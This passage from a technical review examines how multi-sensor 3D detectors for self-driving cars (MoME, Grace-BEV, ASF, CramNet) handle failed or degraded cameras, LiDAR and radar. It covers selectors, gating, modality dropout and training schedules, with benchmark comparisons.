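- The primary is wrong, the guardian rejects its answer, and the fallback is wrong too.
- The primary is right, but the guardian rejects its answer and the fallback is wrong.

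Each case has a probability of at most ε², so the total is at most 3ε². If ε is one in a thousand, the combined system fails at most three times in a million. The guardian acts as a selector. This bound holds only if the guardian doesn't err in the same situations as the primary or the fallback.

Amnon Shashua, Mobileye's chief executive, says that a car with two independent subsystems can keep driving safely when one fails, while a car with early sensor fusion has to stop immediately. His claim about early fusion is too general, because some fused networks, such as Grace-BEV, keep working without a sensor. His claim about independent subsystems is plausible, but the company's documents support it with demonstrations and arguments rather than accuracy figures for a car that has lost a subsystem.

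### Easy to test, but costly to choose wrongly

The main advantage of separate models is that engineers can test each one alone. A camera-only model gives the same output whether the LiDAR is working, broken or returning false points, so its results on ordinary driving data also apply when the LiDAR fails. Engineers can also replace one model without retraining the others if the models share no layers.

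The selector and the switches from one model to another still need their own tests. Seven models have 42 possible switches, each of which can disturb object tracking.

The main weakness is that a wrong choice affects the whole output. For example, a selector might keep running BEVFusion after the LiDAR has failed instead of switching to a camera-only model. If it makes this mistake in one frame out of ten, the average score drops by only about 3 points, but the car may detect nothing in those frames. HydraFusion reduces this risk by running three branches at once, which requires more computation than running one.

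Separate models also treat a sensor as either usable or not, although many faults are partial. A selector that switched from BEVFusion to the camera-only model while four LiDAR beams still worked would discard useful data and lose accuracy. A designer could add a model for thinned LiDAR data, but covering every degree of every fault would require more than 2ⁿ − 1 models.

Finally, a pruned list leaves some sensor failures without a matching model. HydraFusion has no branch that joins camera and radar features, which a car would ideally use if only its LiDAR failed. It can still run camera and radar branches separately and merge their boxes, but it can't combine a faint trace in the image with a faint radar echo. In Mobileye's two-part design, if snow covers the cameras and the LiDAR, only the radar is left, and the car can continue only if its radar-LiDAR subsystem also works without LiDAR.

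## Choosing a path inside one network

A designer can build one network with several internal paths instead of training a separate model for each set of sensors. The paths share encoders, and a selector sets how much each path contributes. This allows finer-scale selection than switching between whole models. MoME, the camera-LiDAR detector from Park and colleagues, selects one path for each possible object. Grace-BEV, from Zhang and colleagues, blends two paths using one weight for the whole frame.

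### How MoME picks a decoder for each object

MoME encodes the LiDAR points as a bird's-eye-view grid and each of the six camera images as a grid of image features. It searches these features with object queries. Each query is a list of numbers that stands for one possible object, and it has a reference point, the 3D position where the search starts. Each of the decoder's six layers compares the query with the features and updates it, giving the most weight to the features that match best. After the last layer, the query yields a box and a class score.

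MoME has three decoders that share the same weights. One reads only camera features, one reads only LiDAR features, and one reads both. If a query goes to the camera decoder, corrupted LiDAR features cannot affect the box predicted for that query.

The selector handles each query in four steps:

1. It projects the reference point onto the LiDAR grid and into one of the camera images.
2. A local attention mask hides everything except a small window around each projected point. The LiDAR window is 5 by 5 cells, or 3 by 3 metres. The camera window is 15 by 15 positions on a grid of 40 by 100. Of the 56,400 feature positions in a frame, the selector sees at most 250.
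3. An attention layer summarises the visible features, and a further layer turns the summary into a score s for each decoder.
4. The selector converts the scores into probabilities, pₖ = exp(sₖ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), and sends the query to the decoder with the highest one.

If the combined decoder scores 2.0, the camera decoder 0.5 and the LiDAR decoder −1.0, their probabilities are about 0.79, 0.18 and 0.04, so this query goes to the combined decoder.

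The mask matters most when only part of the view is missing. When Park and colleagues limited the LiDAR's view to the 120 degrees ahead, MoME scored 50.6 mAP with the mask and 25.7 with a selector that attended to the whole frame. With no LiDAR, it scored 42.5 with the mask and 42.3 without it. Apparently, a selector without the mask can detect a dead LiDAR but does poorly at identifying which objects are on the blind side.

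To train the selector, Park and colleagues removed the LiDAR data from a third of the frames and the camera images from another third. Every query in a frame received the same label:

- LiDAR removed: camera decoder
- cameras removed: LiDAR decoder
- nothing removed: combined decoder

The training error for a query is −log p, where p is the probability the selector gave the labelled decoder. In the example above, the error is 0.24 if the label is "combined" and 1.74 if it is "camera".

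These labels record which sensor was missing, so they don't always identify the decoder that would have done best. A distant cyclist with no LiDAR points on it is labelled "combined" whenever the LiDAR is running, even if the camera decoder would have drawn a better box. HydraFusion instead trained its learned gate on each branch's measured loss, and Zhou and colleagues propose a similar target for their untested failover design.

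### Where the queries go

Park and colleagues counted how many queries the selector sent to each decoder:

| Condition | Combined | LiDAR | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean data | 94% | 0% | 6% |
| No LiDAR | 8% | 0% | 92% |
| No cameras | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| LiDAR covers only the 120 degrees ahead | 38% | 0% | 62% |
| Mud on the lenses | 81% | 15% | 4% |
| Half of the objects lose their LiDAR points | 90% | 0% | 10% |
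| Simulated fog | 99% | 0% | 1% |
| Simulated snow | 95% | 0% | 5% |
| Real rain or night | 99% | 0% | 1% |

With the narrowed LiDAR view, two thirds of the surroundings have no LiDAR data, and 62% of queries go to the camera decoder. The selector seems to apply what it learned about total LiDAR loss to each region separately. A window in a region without LiDAR data looks much like a window in a frame with no LiDAR at all, so the selector did not need training on partial views. Park and colleagues similarly suggest that 6% of queries go to the camera decoder on clean data because small or distant objects may have very few LiDAR points.

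Fog is different because both sensors still deliver data. The windows still contain features, but worse ones, and the selector's training included no label for that case. In fog, the selector sends 99% of queries to the combined decoder, more than on clean data.

That may still be the right choice, since fog degrades both sensors and each may still provide useful data. MoME scores 67.9 mAP in this fog, against 66.3 for CMT, the single-decoder design it builds on. But the selector can hardly explain the gain when almost every query takes the same path. A better test would force all queries through each decoder in turn and compare the scores in fog.

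The evidence of bad choices is stronger when the cameras are degraded. In *Post Fusion Bird's Eye View Feature Stabilization for Robust Multimodal 3D Detection*, Dong, Thakkar and colleagues (2026) reran MoME with a healthy LiDAR and three kinds of damage to all six cameras. It scored 63.8 mAP with no images, 50.7 with simulated rain on the lenses, and 44.6 in simulated near-darkness. The darkness simulation cut a half-bright pixel to about 2% of full brightness and added noise. Discarding the images would have raised the score by about 13 points in the rain test and 19 in the dark.

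MoME had the highest clean score of the six existing detectors in this comparison, but the lowest in both of those tests. Dong and colleagues do not report where the selector sent the queries. The most likely explanation is that it treated wet or dark images as if they came from working cameras, much as it may have treated a LiDAR full of crosstalk as working. A selector trained only on total sensor loss seems to handle missing data well, even when only part of a sensor's data is missing, but it can't be relied on to reject bad data.

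In *SARFusion*, Zhao, Zheng and Li (2026) try to correct this. They still assign each query to one decoder, but they train the selector on degraded sensors as well as missing ones and give it a summary of the weather and lighting across the scene. In bad weather, the selector sends more queries to the single-sensor decoders and leaves a considerable share with the combined decoder. Adding the scene summary raised mAP on clean data from 70.8 to 71.1. They did not measure its separate effect in fog or snow, where it should matter more.

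### Why the most confident decoder is a bad choice

When Park and colleagues ran all three decoders on every query and kept the answer with the highest confidence, mAP on clean data was 33.4, compared with 70.3 for a single combined decoder. Replacing the confidence rule with a learned selector raised mAP to 71.0, and adding the local mask raised it to 71.2.

Choosing by confidence scored 33.4, lower than the 42.5 MoME scored without any LiDAR, when nearly all queries used the decoder for the camera, the weaker sensor.

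Park and colleagues blame uncalibrated confidence scores. Each decoder learns to rank its own boxes, so a score of 0.8 from one decoder may not mean the same thing as 0.8 from another. Suppose the camera decoder's boxes with a confidence of 0.8 are correct half the time, while the combined decoder's boxes at 0.7 are correct 90% of the time. The rule would pick the camera's box every time because its score is higher. It would also rank poor camera boxes above good combined ones across the frame, which would lower average precision.

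Duplicate detections may add to the problem. Training matches each decoder's queries to the real objects separately, so different queries might find the same car in the camera decoder and the combined decoder. Keeping the most confident answer for each query could then produce two boxes for that car. Park and colleagues did not test this. But Zhao and colleagues' score fell from 70.7 to 52.4 when they used several branches without a selector, and they also blame poor coordination between the branches.

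The confidence rule scored misleadingly well on robustness, which Park and colleagues express as the average score under sensor failures divided by the clean score. Its ratio was 113%, which implies an average of about 37.7 mAP with failures, so the detector worked better with a broken sensor than with healthy ones. Losing a sensor may have removed some of the overconfident boxes. Park and colleagues attribute the high ratio to the collapse in clean accuracy rather than to real robustness.

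Scale differences between sensors also appear in other designs. *Uncertainty-Encoded Multi-Modal Fusion for Robust Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2023) finds that 3D LiDAR detectors generally report lower confidence than 2D camera detectors. In *Variance-Guided Spatial Attention Fusion for Robust End-to-End Driving under Asymmetric Sensor Degradation* (2026), the LiDAR's reliability score varies over a wider range than the camera's under matched corruption, partly because the two were trained with different error measures. The paper suggests recalibrating the scores after training, among other remedies. *Cocoon* (Cho, Cao and colleagues, 2024) instead converts both sensors' features to a common form before estimating uncertainty, so that the estimates are comparable for each object. Calibrating on clean data may not be enough, though, because a detector's confidence can stay high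 on input unlike anything in its training.

### How Grace-BEV blends two paths

Grace-BEV builds two versions of the image features on the bird's-eye-view grid. F_A uses the LiDAR to help place the features, and F_B uses only the cameras. The selector computes a weight α from the LiDAR features F_L and mixes the two versions:

s = [mean(F_L), max(F_L)]

α = σ(W₂ · ReLU(W₁ · s))

F_img = α × F_A + (1 − α) × F_B

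For each of the C feature channels, s contains the mean and maximum over the whole grid, so it has 2C numbers. W₁ reduces them to 64, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and W₂ reduces the 64 to one. The function σ, also used in the earlier point-count formula, puts the result between 0 and 1.

The mean reflects how much the LiDAR detects overall, and the maximum reflects its strongest evidence. With no LiDAR data, Grace-BEV scored 25.4 mAP when the selector used only the mean, 29.8 with only the maximum, and 32.8 with both. On clean data, the three versions scored within 0.3 points of one another.

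The mixed image features then meet the raw LiDAR features in a second component, an element-wise gate:

F_cat = [F_L, F_img]

G = σ(h(F_cat))

F_out = align(G ⊙ F_cat)

Here h is a small network that takes each cell and its surroundings as input, ⊙ multiplies matching elements, and "align" converts the result to the format that the detection head expects. The gate G holds a number between 0 and 1 for every channel in every cell, so it can act locally even though α is the same everywhere. For example, if a cell contains a false LiDAR echo with value 5.0 and gate 0.1, and an image feature with value 0.8 and gate 0.9, they enter the next layer as 0.5 and 0.72.

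Zhang and colleagues tested each component on BEVFusion, with sensors randomly removed during training in every version:

| Version | Clean | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither component | 56.1 | 12.1 | 44.1 |
| Weight α only | 67.2 | 28.5 | 56.0 |
| Gate only | 67.5 | 15.5 | 57.8 |
| Both | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The weight accounts for most of the improvement without LiDAR, when the network has to rely on F_B. The gate alone helps slightly more than the weight alone when the cameras fail.

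With no LiDAR input, α still averages about 0.49, so the LiDAR-guided features make up almost half of the mix. The α values for clean and severely degraded frames also overlap substantially. Training adjusts α to reduce detection errors, not to measure the LiDAR's reliability, and the later layers can learn to compensate for an imperfect mix. The value of α also does not limit the LiDAR's total influence, because the raw LiDAR features reach the gate separately.

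*Bridging Multimodal Fusion and Expert Routing via Spectral Reliability Descriptors* (2026) combines a colour camera with a second sensor, and its soft selector behaves similarly. When one sensor is entirely absent, only about 62% of the weight moves to the "recovery" expert.

### A learned weight against simple rules

To find out how much the learned selector contributes, Zhang and colleagues kept the finished network and replaced α with other values. The three hand-written rules are the LiDAR point measures described earlier. All scores are mAP:

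| How α is chosen | No LiDAR | 4 LiDAR beams | Narrowed LiDAR view | No cameras | Objects lose points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0 (camera-only features) | 31.6 | 32.6 | 38.0 | 49.8 | 43.3 | 39.1 |
| Always 1 (LiDAR-guided features) | 0.0 | 0.1 | 10.2 | 61.2 | 25.3 | 19.4 |
| Always 0.5 | 24.1 | 25.6 | 33.7 | 51.6 | 42.6 | 35.5 |
| Random | 22.8 | 24.3 | 32.8 | 50.7 | 41.9 | 34.5 |
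| Point count | 29.1 | 44.8 | 36.6 | 58.9 | 53.8 | 44.6 |
| Point density | 29.4 | 45.3 | 37.0 | 59.4 | 54.2 | 45.1 |
| View coverage | 28.9 | 44.5 | 37.4 | 58.7 | 53.5 | 44.6 |
| Learned | 32.8 | 46.9 | 41.1 | 63.6 | 59.9 | 48.9 |

The learned selector has the best score in every column. Without LiDAR, it scores only 1.2 points higher than always using the camera-only features, although its NDS is 4.6 points higher. For that failure, a usable camera path matters much more than a well-chosen weight.

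The comparison may also favour the learned selector. Every row uses a network trained with that selector, so the later layers are adapted to the weights it produces. A network trained from the start with one of the rules might do better than that rule does in the table.

Essl, Moscati and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this in *SB-BEVFusion*. They trained a version of BEVFusion that takes an equal average of camera and LiDAR features when both sensors deliver data. Over five kinds of corruption, it kept an average of 76.8% of its clean NDS, against 74.9% for the original BEVFusion and 76.6% for UniBEV, a detector designed for missing sensors. The comparison with Grace-BEV is indirect, because Grace-BEV mixes two kinds of image features instead of camera and LiDAR features. Still, a fixed average is not necessarily a poor choice if the network learns to work with it.

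The column for no LiDAR is also hard to reconcile with the rest of the paper. An empty point cloud should produce the same LiDAR features in every frame, and so the same α. If that α is about 0.49, fixing it at 0.5 should give nearly the same score, yet the table lists 32.8 and 24.1. The three rules should all set α to almost zero when there are no points, so they should match the 31.6 in the first row, but they score about 2 to 3 points less. Some unreported difference between the runs may explain this. Until these discrepancies are resolved, small gaps in that column are weak evidence that one policy is better than another.

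### Does the selector need its own labels?

Park and colleagues trained MoME's selector with explicit labels, while Zhang and colleagues trained Grace-BEV's selector only on detection errors. In *RAF*, Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026) compared the two approaches on K-Radar. They started with L4DR, a detector that fuses LiDAR and 4D radar, and added cameras and a gate that reduces the influence of unreliable parts of the image.

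No dataset records how reliable each part of an image is, so the researchers labelled whole images as clean, fully obscured or mixed. The network learned to make image features resemble the LiDAR-radar features at the same place when the image was clean, and differ from them when it was fully obscured. The degree of resemblance then served as a reliability label for each part of the image.

Without a gate, the detector had an AP of 78.6, measured on box outlines seen from above at an IoU of 0.5. Adding a gate trained only to reduce detection errors lowered the AP to 76.4, while adding one trained with the reliability labels raised it to 80.2. On a second detector, 3D-LRF, the full-box AP was 39.1 without a gate, 33.1 with a gate trained without the labels, and 41.9 with a gate trained with them.

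The scene summary in SARFusion is also an example of how a poorly trained estimate of reliability can be worse than none. With training on descriptions of the scene, the summary raised mAP on clean data from 70.8 to 71.1. Without that training, it lowered mAP to 69.6.

Grace-BEV is a counterexample, since its selector improved detection without labels of its own. One possible reason is that Zhang and colleagues removed whole sensors during training, so a bad weight causes large errors and gives the selector a clear training signal. Ordinary bad weather gives a weaker signal. If this explanation is right, explicit labels should be most useful for the partial degradation that MoME's selector handles poorly.

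### Hard switching against soft mixing

The two designs need different training partly because of how they choose. In hard switching, a small change in the selector's scores usually leaves the same decoder with the highest score, so the boxes and the detection error don't change. The error therefore doesn't show how to adjust the scores, and MoME's selector needs labels. The selector in soft mixing can learn directly from the detection error, because a small change in α slightly changes the features and therefore the error.

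Hard switching keeps bad data out completely if the selector chooses correctly. Suppose a camera feature has the correct value of 1.0 and a corrupted LiDAR feature has a value of 9.0. A correct hard choice gives 1.0, a wrong one gives 9.0, and an equal mix gives 5.0. The mix limits the damage from a wrong choice, but it also lets in some of the error when the selector has correctly identified the corrupted feature.

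Lin, Huang and colleagues (2026) show in *AW-MoE* how much accuracy a detector can lose by running the wrong expert. Their detector has seven experts, one for each kind of weather in K-Radar, and runs only one at a time. With a selector that used point clouds, the detector ran the right expert in 71.3% of frames and had a full-box AP of 52.8 at an IoU of 0.3. With a selector that used camera images, those figures rose to 99.0% and 83.9.

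How much AP fell depended more on the weather than on how often the selector chose wrong. In fog, the point-cloud selector was right in 51.9% of frames, but AP was only 11.4, against 95.3 with the image-based selector. In overcast conditions, the point-cloud selector was right in only 12.0% of frames, yet AP was 89.3, against 90.0. Confusing two similar experts barely lowers AP, so a selector's accuracy is a poor guide to AP unless one also knows which experts it confuses.

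Lin and colleagues also tried combining the boxes from the two or three most probable experts. Overall AP was 83.9 with one expert, 84.2 with two and 83.2 with three. However, their image-based selector almost always chose the right expert, so there were few mistakes that combining experts could offset.

In RAF, the strength of the gate made little difference either. L4DR's outline AP was 78.6 without a gate, 81.4 when the gate fully suppressed the image features judged least reliable, and 82.0 when it kept 20% of them. Full suppression gave the higher full-box score, 58.5 against 57.4. Park, Jeong and Yoon conclude that their reliability map is accurate enough to support full suppression.

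Soft mixing has a clearer advantage when a fault is partial. With four LiDAR beams left, Grace-BEV scores 32.6 mAP using just the camera-only features, 0.1 using just the LiDAR-guided ones, and 46.9 using the learned mix. A hard selector that always picked the better of the two for each kind of failure in the table would average 41.3, against 48.9 for the learned mix. But Zhang and colleagues trained this network on mixtures, so it is a poor test of hard switching in general.

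A single weight for the whole frame is poorly suited to faults on one side of the car. Zhang and colleagues list this as a limitation and suggest weights that vary by location. Their comparison doesn't show how much this would help, because MoME was 7.5 points ahead of Grace-BEV with a narrowed LiDAR view but also 7.8 points ahead with no LiDAR, where location makes no difference. The test of MoME with and without its local mask is better evidence for choosing by location.

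Finally, a design can switch hard for sensor loss and mix softly for everything else. Essl and colleagues do roughly this, averaging the features when both sensors deliver data and passing on only the surviving sensor's features when one is absent. Even when the switch is correct, accuracy is limited by how well the network performs with the surviving sensor alone. Without cameras, their detector scores 64.5 mAP, against 56.4 for the original BEVFusion. Without LiDAR, it scores 20.0, far better than BEVFusion's 1.1 in the same test but well below UniBEV's 35.0.

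## Training one network to work with any set of sensors

MoME and Grace-BEV each contain a selector that chooses or weights paths. A network can also process whatever sensor data arrive without a selector. It then needs a way to combine features that still works when some are missing, and its training must include cases with missing sensors.

### How ASF joins the sensors

Paek and Kong designed availability-aware sensor fusion (ASF) for a camera, a LiDAR and a 4D radar. Three existing encoders turn the data into bird's-eye-view grids of the same size, with cells 0.4 metres wide. A car then occupies the same cells in all three grids, but the numbers in those cells have little in common, because each encoder describes the car in its own way. ASF combines the grids in four steps:

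1. It divides each grid into patches of 2 by 2 cells.
2. A small network for each sensor converts every patch into a list of 256 numbers. Paek and Kong call this unified canonical projection. The three networks have separate weights but train against the same reference, so a car should produce similar lists whichever sensor detects it.
3. At each location, an attention layer compares the sensors' lists with a learned reference list and takes a weighted average.
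4. A normalisation step rescales the result, so that the detection head receives similar numbers whether they came from one sensor or three.

In the standard form of attention, the weight of sensor s in step 3 is:

wₛ = exp(q · kₛ / √d) / Σ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

Here q is the reference list, kₛ is the list from sensor s, d is the length of the lists, and the sum runs over the sensors. If q · kₛ / √d is 1.0 for the camera, 3.0 for the LiDAR and 2.0 for the radar, their weights are 0.09, 0.67 and 0.24. If the LiDAR drops out of the sum, the camera's weight rises to 0.27 and the radar's to 0.73. In the earlier fixed-layer example, losing the LiDAR cut a cyclist's score from 1.0 to 0.2. Attention avoids this drop because the remaining weights always add up to 1.

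ASF is trained without labels for which sensors are reliable. Paek and Kong argue that the reference list comes to resemble the features of sensors that were working during training, so damaged features match it poorly and get little weight. In their bad-weather examples, most of the weight moves to the radar.

ASF compares each patch only with the other sensors' patches at the same location, which saves a great deal of computation but relies on accurate alignment. If the camera's depth estimate is wrong, ASF combines features from different pieces of road. ASF also only partly brings the sensors' features into a common space. In Paek and Kong's plots, LiDAR and radar features cluster together while camera features stay further apart, and they name the camera network as ASF's main weakness.

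### A loss for all seven combinations

For every training example, ASF adds up the detection errors for all seven combinations of its three sensors:

L = Σ (classification error + box error), summed over the seven combinations

The full set of sensors therefore supplies only one of the seven terms in the total error, and three of the others leave out the LiDAR, so the network cannot lower that total much by getting good at LiDAR alone.

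According to the earlier version of the paper, Paek and Kong trained the three encoders separately for 11 epochs (passes through the training data), then froze them while the fusion layers learned. This stops a strong LiDAR from holding back the camera encoder, which finishes learning before its output is combined with the LiDAR's.

Adding the combination loss raised AP from 77.5 to 79.3 for cars and from 60.2 to 60.4 for buses and trucks, measured on full 3D boxes at an IoU of 0.3. These scores appear to come from tests with all three sensors working. They show that training on reduced sets of sensors did not reduce accuracy with the full set, but they don't measure how much the loss helps when a sensor is missing, which is its main purpose.

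### Modality dropout

Summing over every combination soon takes a lot of computation as the number of sensors grows. Modality dropout instead samples combinations by removing randomly chosen sensors entirely for each training example or batch. Ordinary dropout, a much older technique, sets randomly chosen values inside a network to zero, so every sensor still contributes.

Designers have used several sampling rules:

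- Hwang, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2022), in *CramNet*, an early example from Waymo, removed one sensor from 20% of examples, choosing camera or radar with equal probability. Both sensors were present in the other 80%.
- *Cross Modal Transformer* (2023), which introduced the camera-LiDAR detector CMT, used both sensors 50% of the time, cameras alone 25% and LiDAR alone 25%. Zhang and colleagues adopted these figures for Grace-BEV.
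- *When More Modalities Hurt* (2026), on diagnosing faults in heavy vehicles, removed each of three inputs independently with a probability of 0.2. All three remain in 51.2% of batches, two in 38.4% and one in 9.6%. In the last 0.8%, where chance would remove everything, the rule keeps the strongest input.

Removing the dominant sensor during training also gives the weaker one more to learn from. In *CCF*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted how many LiDAR and image queries a camera-LiDAR detector matched to real objects during training. Each example produced an average of 9.375 matches for LiDAR queries and 0.25 for image queries, a ratio of 37.5 to 1. Without LiDAR, every match has to come from an image query.

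CramNet's results depended on where in the network the removal took place. It finds foreground points in the camera image and the radar image, places both sets in a shared 3D space, and detects objects there. Hwang and colleagues measured AP on box outlines seen from above, at an IoU of 0.5, on the RADIATE dataset:

| What training removed at random | AP |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 56.2 |
| Scattered feature values (ordinary dropout) | 57.0 |
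| One sensor's raw input | 55.8 |
| One sensor's 3D points | 58.6 |
| The features attached to one sensor's points | 61.2 |

The last version keeps the points' positions and erases only the features the network has computed for them. Hwang and colleagues suggest that this lets the earlier layers keep learning normally. However, it only partly simulates a failed sensor, which would supply no positions either. The gain was also smaller, from 60.2 to 62.1, when CramNet included its mechanism for correcting camera depths with radar.

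Modality dropout raised the CMT detector's mAP on nuScenes from 48.7 to 61.7 with LiDAR alone and from 0.0 to 38.3 with cameras alone. The score with both sensors also rose, from 69.1 to 70.3. Versions of CMT built for one sensor scored 62.4 with LiDAR and 40.6 with cameras, so the single network came within 2.3 points of each.

### When dropout makes a detector worse

Zhang and colleagues applied the same 50/25/25 rule to the MIT version of BEVFusion without changing its design, and clean accuracy fell by almost 11 points. They also tested *UniBEV* (2023), a detector that uses modality dropout on bird's-eye-view features and has a fusion step designed for missing sensors. All scores are mAP:

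| Condition | BEVFusion | BEVFusion with dropout | UniBEV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 66.9 | 56.1 | 63.2 |
| No LiDAR | 0.0 | 12.1 | 33.5 |
| 4 LiDAR beams | 41.2 | 18.1 | 45.3 |
| LiDAR covers only the 120 degrees ahead | 20.2 | 11.8 | 38.9 |
| Half of the objects lose their LiDAR points | 34.3 | 22.5 | 57.2 |
| No cameras | 56.2 | 44.1 | 57.1 |

Dropout improved BEVFusion's score only when the LiDAR was completely absent, and that score was still little more than a third of the 32.6 that a camera-only detector reaches. Dropout made every other result worse, including the score without cameras, even though the training had covered that failure.

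The fixed layer from the earlier example suggests one reason. That layer scored a cell as 0.2 × camera evidence + 0.8 × LiDAR evidence and reported an object above 0.5. To detect a cyclist with either sensor alone, it needs both weights above 0.5, say 0.6 and 0.6. But then a reflection that produces camera evidence of 1 in an empty cell scores 0.6, and the layer reports an object even though a working LiDAR detects nothing there. With the old weights, the score was 0.2 and the layer reported no object. After training for missing sensors, the layer can no longer use one sensor to overrule the other. A network that rescales its weights according to which sensors are present, as ASF does, avoids this compromise.

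This explanation is untested, and another result conflicts with the table. *Cross Modal Transformer* also trained BEVFusion with modality dropout and reported about 68 mAP with both sensors, 63 with LiDAR alone and 32 with cameras alone. The two papers may have used different camera branches. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the camera branch needs LiDAR data to place image features, which dropout cannot supply. Different training lengths could also matter. The fall from 66.9 to 56.1 therefore suggests that adding dropout to an unsuitable design can reduce accuracy, but it is a poor estimate of how much accuracy is usually lost with dropout.

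Studies outside driving report smaller drops in accuracy with all inputs. *AffectVerse* (2026), on recognising emotions, found that a dropout rate of 0.15 lowered this accuracy by 0.57 points and reduced the loss from missing inputs by 63%. A rate of 0.30 almost eliminated that loss but lowered accuracy with all inputs by 1.95 points. *PULSE* (2026), on everyday activities recorded with body-worn and other sensors, found that a rate of 0.3 made no statistically significant difference to accuracy with all inputs and raised accuracy by 5.6 points when motion-capture data were missing.

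### Training the camera path first

Zhang and colleagues kept modality dropout in Grace-BEV but introduced it only after the camera path could work alone. Their training has three stages:

1. They start the camera path from a pre-trained camera-only detector and train it for one epoch without LiDAR.
2. They freeze the camera path and both encoders, and train only the selector and the fusion gate for three epochs, using the 50/25/25 rule.
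3. They unfreeze everything and train for three more epochs under the same rule. The learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment, is a hundredth of that in the second stage, so this stage makes only fine corrections.

The order resembles ASF's, except that ASF never unfreezes its encoders. Zhang and colleagues then changed or removed parts of the procedure:

| Training procedure | Clean | No LiDAR | No cameras |
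|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together from the start | 41.6 | 4.8 | 38.9 |
| Without stage 1 | 23.4 | 2.1 | 21.8 |
| Stage 1 without the pre-trained detector | 64.2 | 17.6 | 55.1 |
| Without stage 2 | 65.1 | 21.4 | 56.8 |
| Stage 2 with the encoders unfrozen | 65.6 | 24.7 | 57.4 |
| All three stages | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |

The camera path's starting point matters most. Starting stage 1 from scratch lowers the score by 4.1 points on clean data and 15.2 points without LiDAR. The drop is smaller on clean data because a working LiDAR compensates for the weaker camera path. If the encoders aren't frozen during stage 2, the score without LiDAR drops by 8.1 points, because the selector has to learn from features that are still changing.

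The two lowest scores on clean data, 23.4 and 41.6, seem to come from networks that had not finished training. A LiDAR-only CenterPoint scores 56.3 on the same data, so a fusion network with a healthy LiDAR should not score this low. The learning rates in stages 2 and 3 are small and the schedule is only seven epochs, which suits a network that starts from good weights but not one that starts from poor ones. Longer training might close part of the gap for end-to-end learning. The comparison is better evidence for starting from a good camera detector than for the exact order of the stages.

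### How often to remove each sensor

In another test, Zhang and colleagues kept both sensors in half of the training examples and divided the other half differently between LiDAR loss and camera loss:

| LiDAR removed | Cameras removed | Clean | No LiDAR | No cameras |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 67.8 | 5.2 | 60.8 |
| 10% | 40% | 68.0 | 22.1 | 62.7 |
| 25% | 25% | 68.3 | 32.8 | 63.6 |
| 40% | 10% | 68.1 | 31.5 | 53.5 |
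| 50% | 0% | 67.5 | 32.0 | 34.8 |

If training never removes the LiDAR, Grace-BEV scores only 5.2 when tested without it. Its camera path had reached 32.6 as a separate detector after stage 1, so the layers after that path must also learn to work with camera features alone. Removing the LiDAR from one training example in ten recovers most of the loss.

Training a network to handle the loss of one sensor can make it worse at handling the loss of another. When training removed only the LiDAR, the score without cameras was 34.8, far below the 56.2 of a BEVFusion trained without dropout. The network had apparently come to depend on its cameras. The score without cameras was also lower when training removed them from 50% of examples than from 25%. Accuracy with both sensors working hardly changed between the rows, but every row keeps 50% of examples intact, so the test does not show how much dropout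 a network can tolerate overall.

### Total loss or a mix of faults

Modality dropout trains a network only for complete sensor failures, but fog, dirt and interference can degrade a sensor's data while leaving it running. In *Robust Multimodal mmWave Beam Prediction under Sensor Degradation*, Hosseini, Vuckovic and colleagues (2026) trained networks for both complete failures and degraded data. Their task was to predict which of 64 narrow radio beams a roadside base station should aim at a passing car, using the station's camera and LiDAR and the car's satellite position. Predicting the beam is faster than trying all 64.

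Their network has one branch per sensor and joins the features near the end. During training, each branch also makes its own prediction, and its error has a weight of 0.8 in the total loss, compared with 1 for the joint prediction. Like ASF's combination loss, this trains the network to do the task from each sensor alone.

For total-loss training, Hosseini and colleagues removed one of the three sensors from 15% of examples. A harsher version removed one or two. The mixed training used these proportions:

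- 50% of examples were clean.
- 20% had a partial fault in one sensor, such as camera blur, simulated fog, missing LiDAR cells or a frozen satellite position.
- 20% had one sensor missing.
- 10% had one sensor missing and a partial fault in another.

Neither approach reduced accuracy on clean data. The network chose the best beam in 48% of cases without any fault training, 50% with single-sensor removal and 49% with the mix. Under every fault tested, the mixed training improved on training the same network only on clean data, by as much as 32 percentage points when the LiDAR was missing and the camera image was blurred. On 100 consecutive clean samples, the share with the correct beam among the top three guesses rose from 69% to 76%, and the longest run of successes rose from 16 to 32. A difference of seven samples out of 100 could easily be luck, particularly when neighbouring samples are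 so alike.

The study doesn't show which kind of training is better, because Hosseini and colleagues tested each network only on the kinds of fault it had trained on. They never tested the total-loss networks on blur or a frozen position. A direct comparison would test both kinds of network on the same partial faults.

### Failures missing from the training data

A network transfers most easily to a more severe version of a fault it saw in training. Hosseini and colleagues trained with a blur filter 7 pixels wide and tested with one 40 pixels wide. In testing, they also removed 70% of occupied LiDAR cells, up from 40% in training, and increased the drift in the satellite position about sevenfold. The mixed training still beat clean training in all three tests.

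Other methods transfer less reliably, even when only the amount of missing data changes. *General Incomplete Multimodal Learning via Dynamic Quality Perception* (2026) trained three audio-visual models with 20, 40 and 60% of the data masked, then tested them at 10, 30, 50 and 70%, never more than 10 points outside the training range. The paper's own method lost little performance, but the other two got noticeably worse. *MuteBench* (2026), which covers medical and wearable sensors, describes a model trained with at most 40% of its inputs removed. With half of the inputs missing, the model's AUROC, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance, fell from 0.956 to 0.864. Some of that drop would occur with any training, because the model has less information to use.

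Training on total sensor loss is more useful when it also prepares a network for partial faults, since no designer can simulate every partial fault. CMT trained with all six cameras removed at once, yet losing one camera lowered its NDS by an average of only 0.7 points. When Hwang and colleagues added random noise to the camera images, CramNet, which had trained with missing features, scored 2 to 10 points higher than a version without dropout.

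Grace-BEV was also trained only on total sensor loss. Zhang and colleagues found that it beat the three detectors it was built on at every severity of simulated fog, snow, sunlight, rain and darkness, by 1.0 to 7.0 mAP. It also stayed ahead of BEVFusion when they turned the LiDAR by up to 5 degrees relative to the cameras, or delayed one sensor by up to three frames. Dropout alone can't explain these results, because BEVFusion with dropout did much worse than plain BEVFusion on every partial LiDAR fault. The separate camera path, the gate and the staged training more likely explain them. In the heaviest snow, though, Grace-BEV's advantage was too small to matter, since its best score was 2.6.

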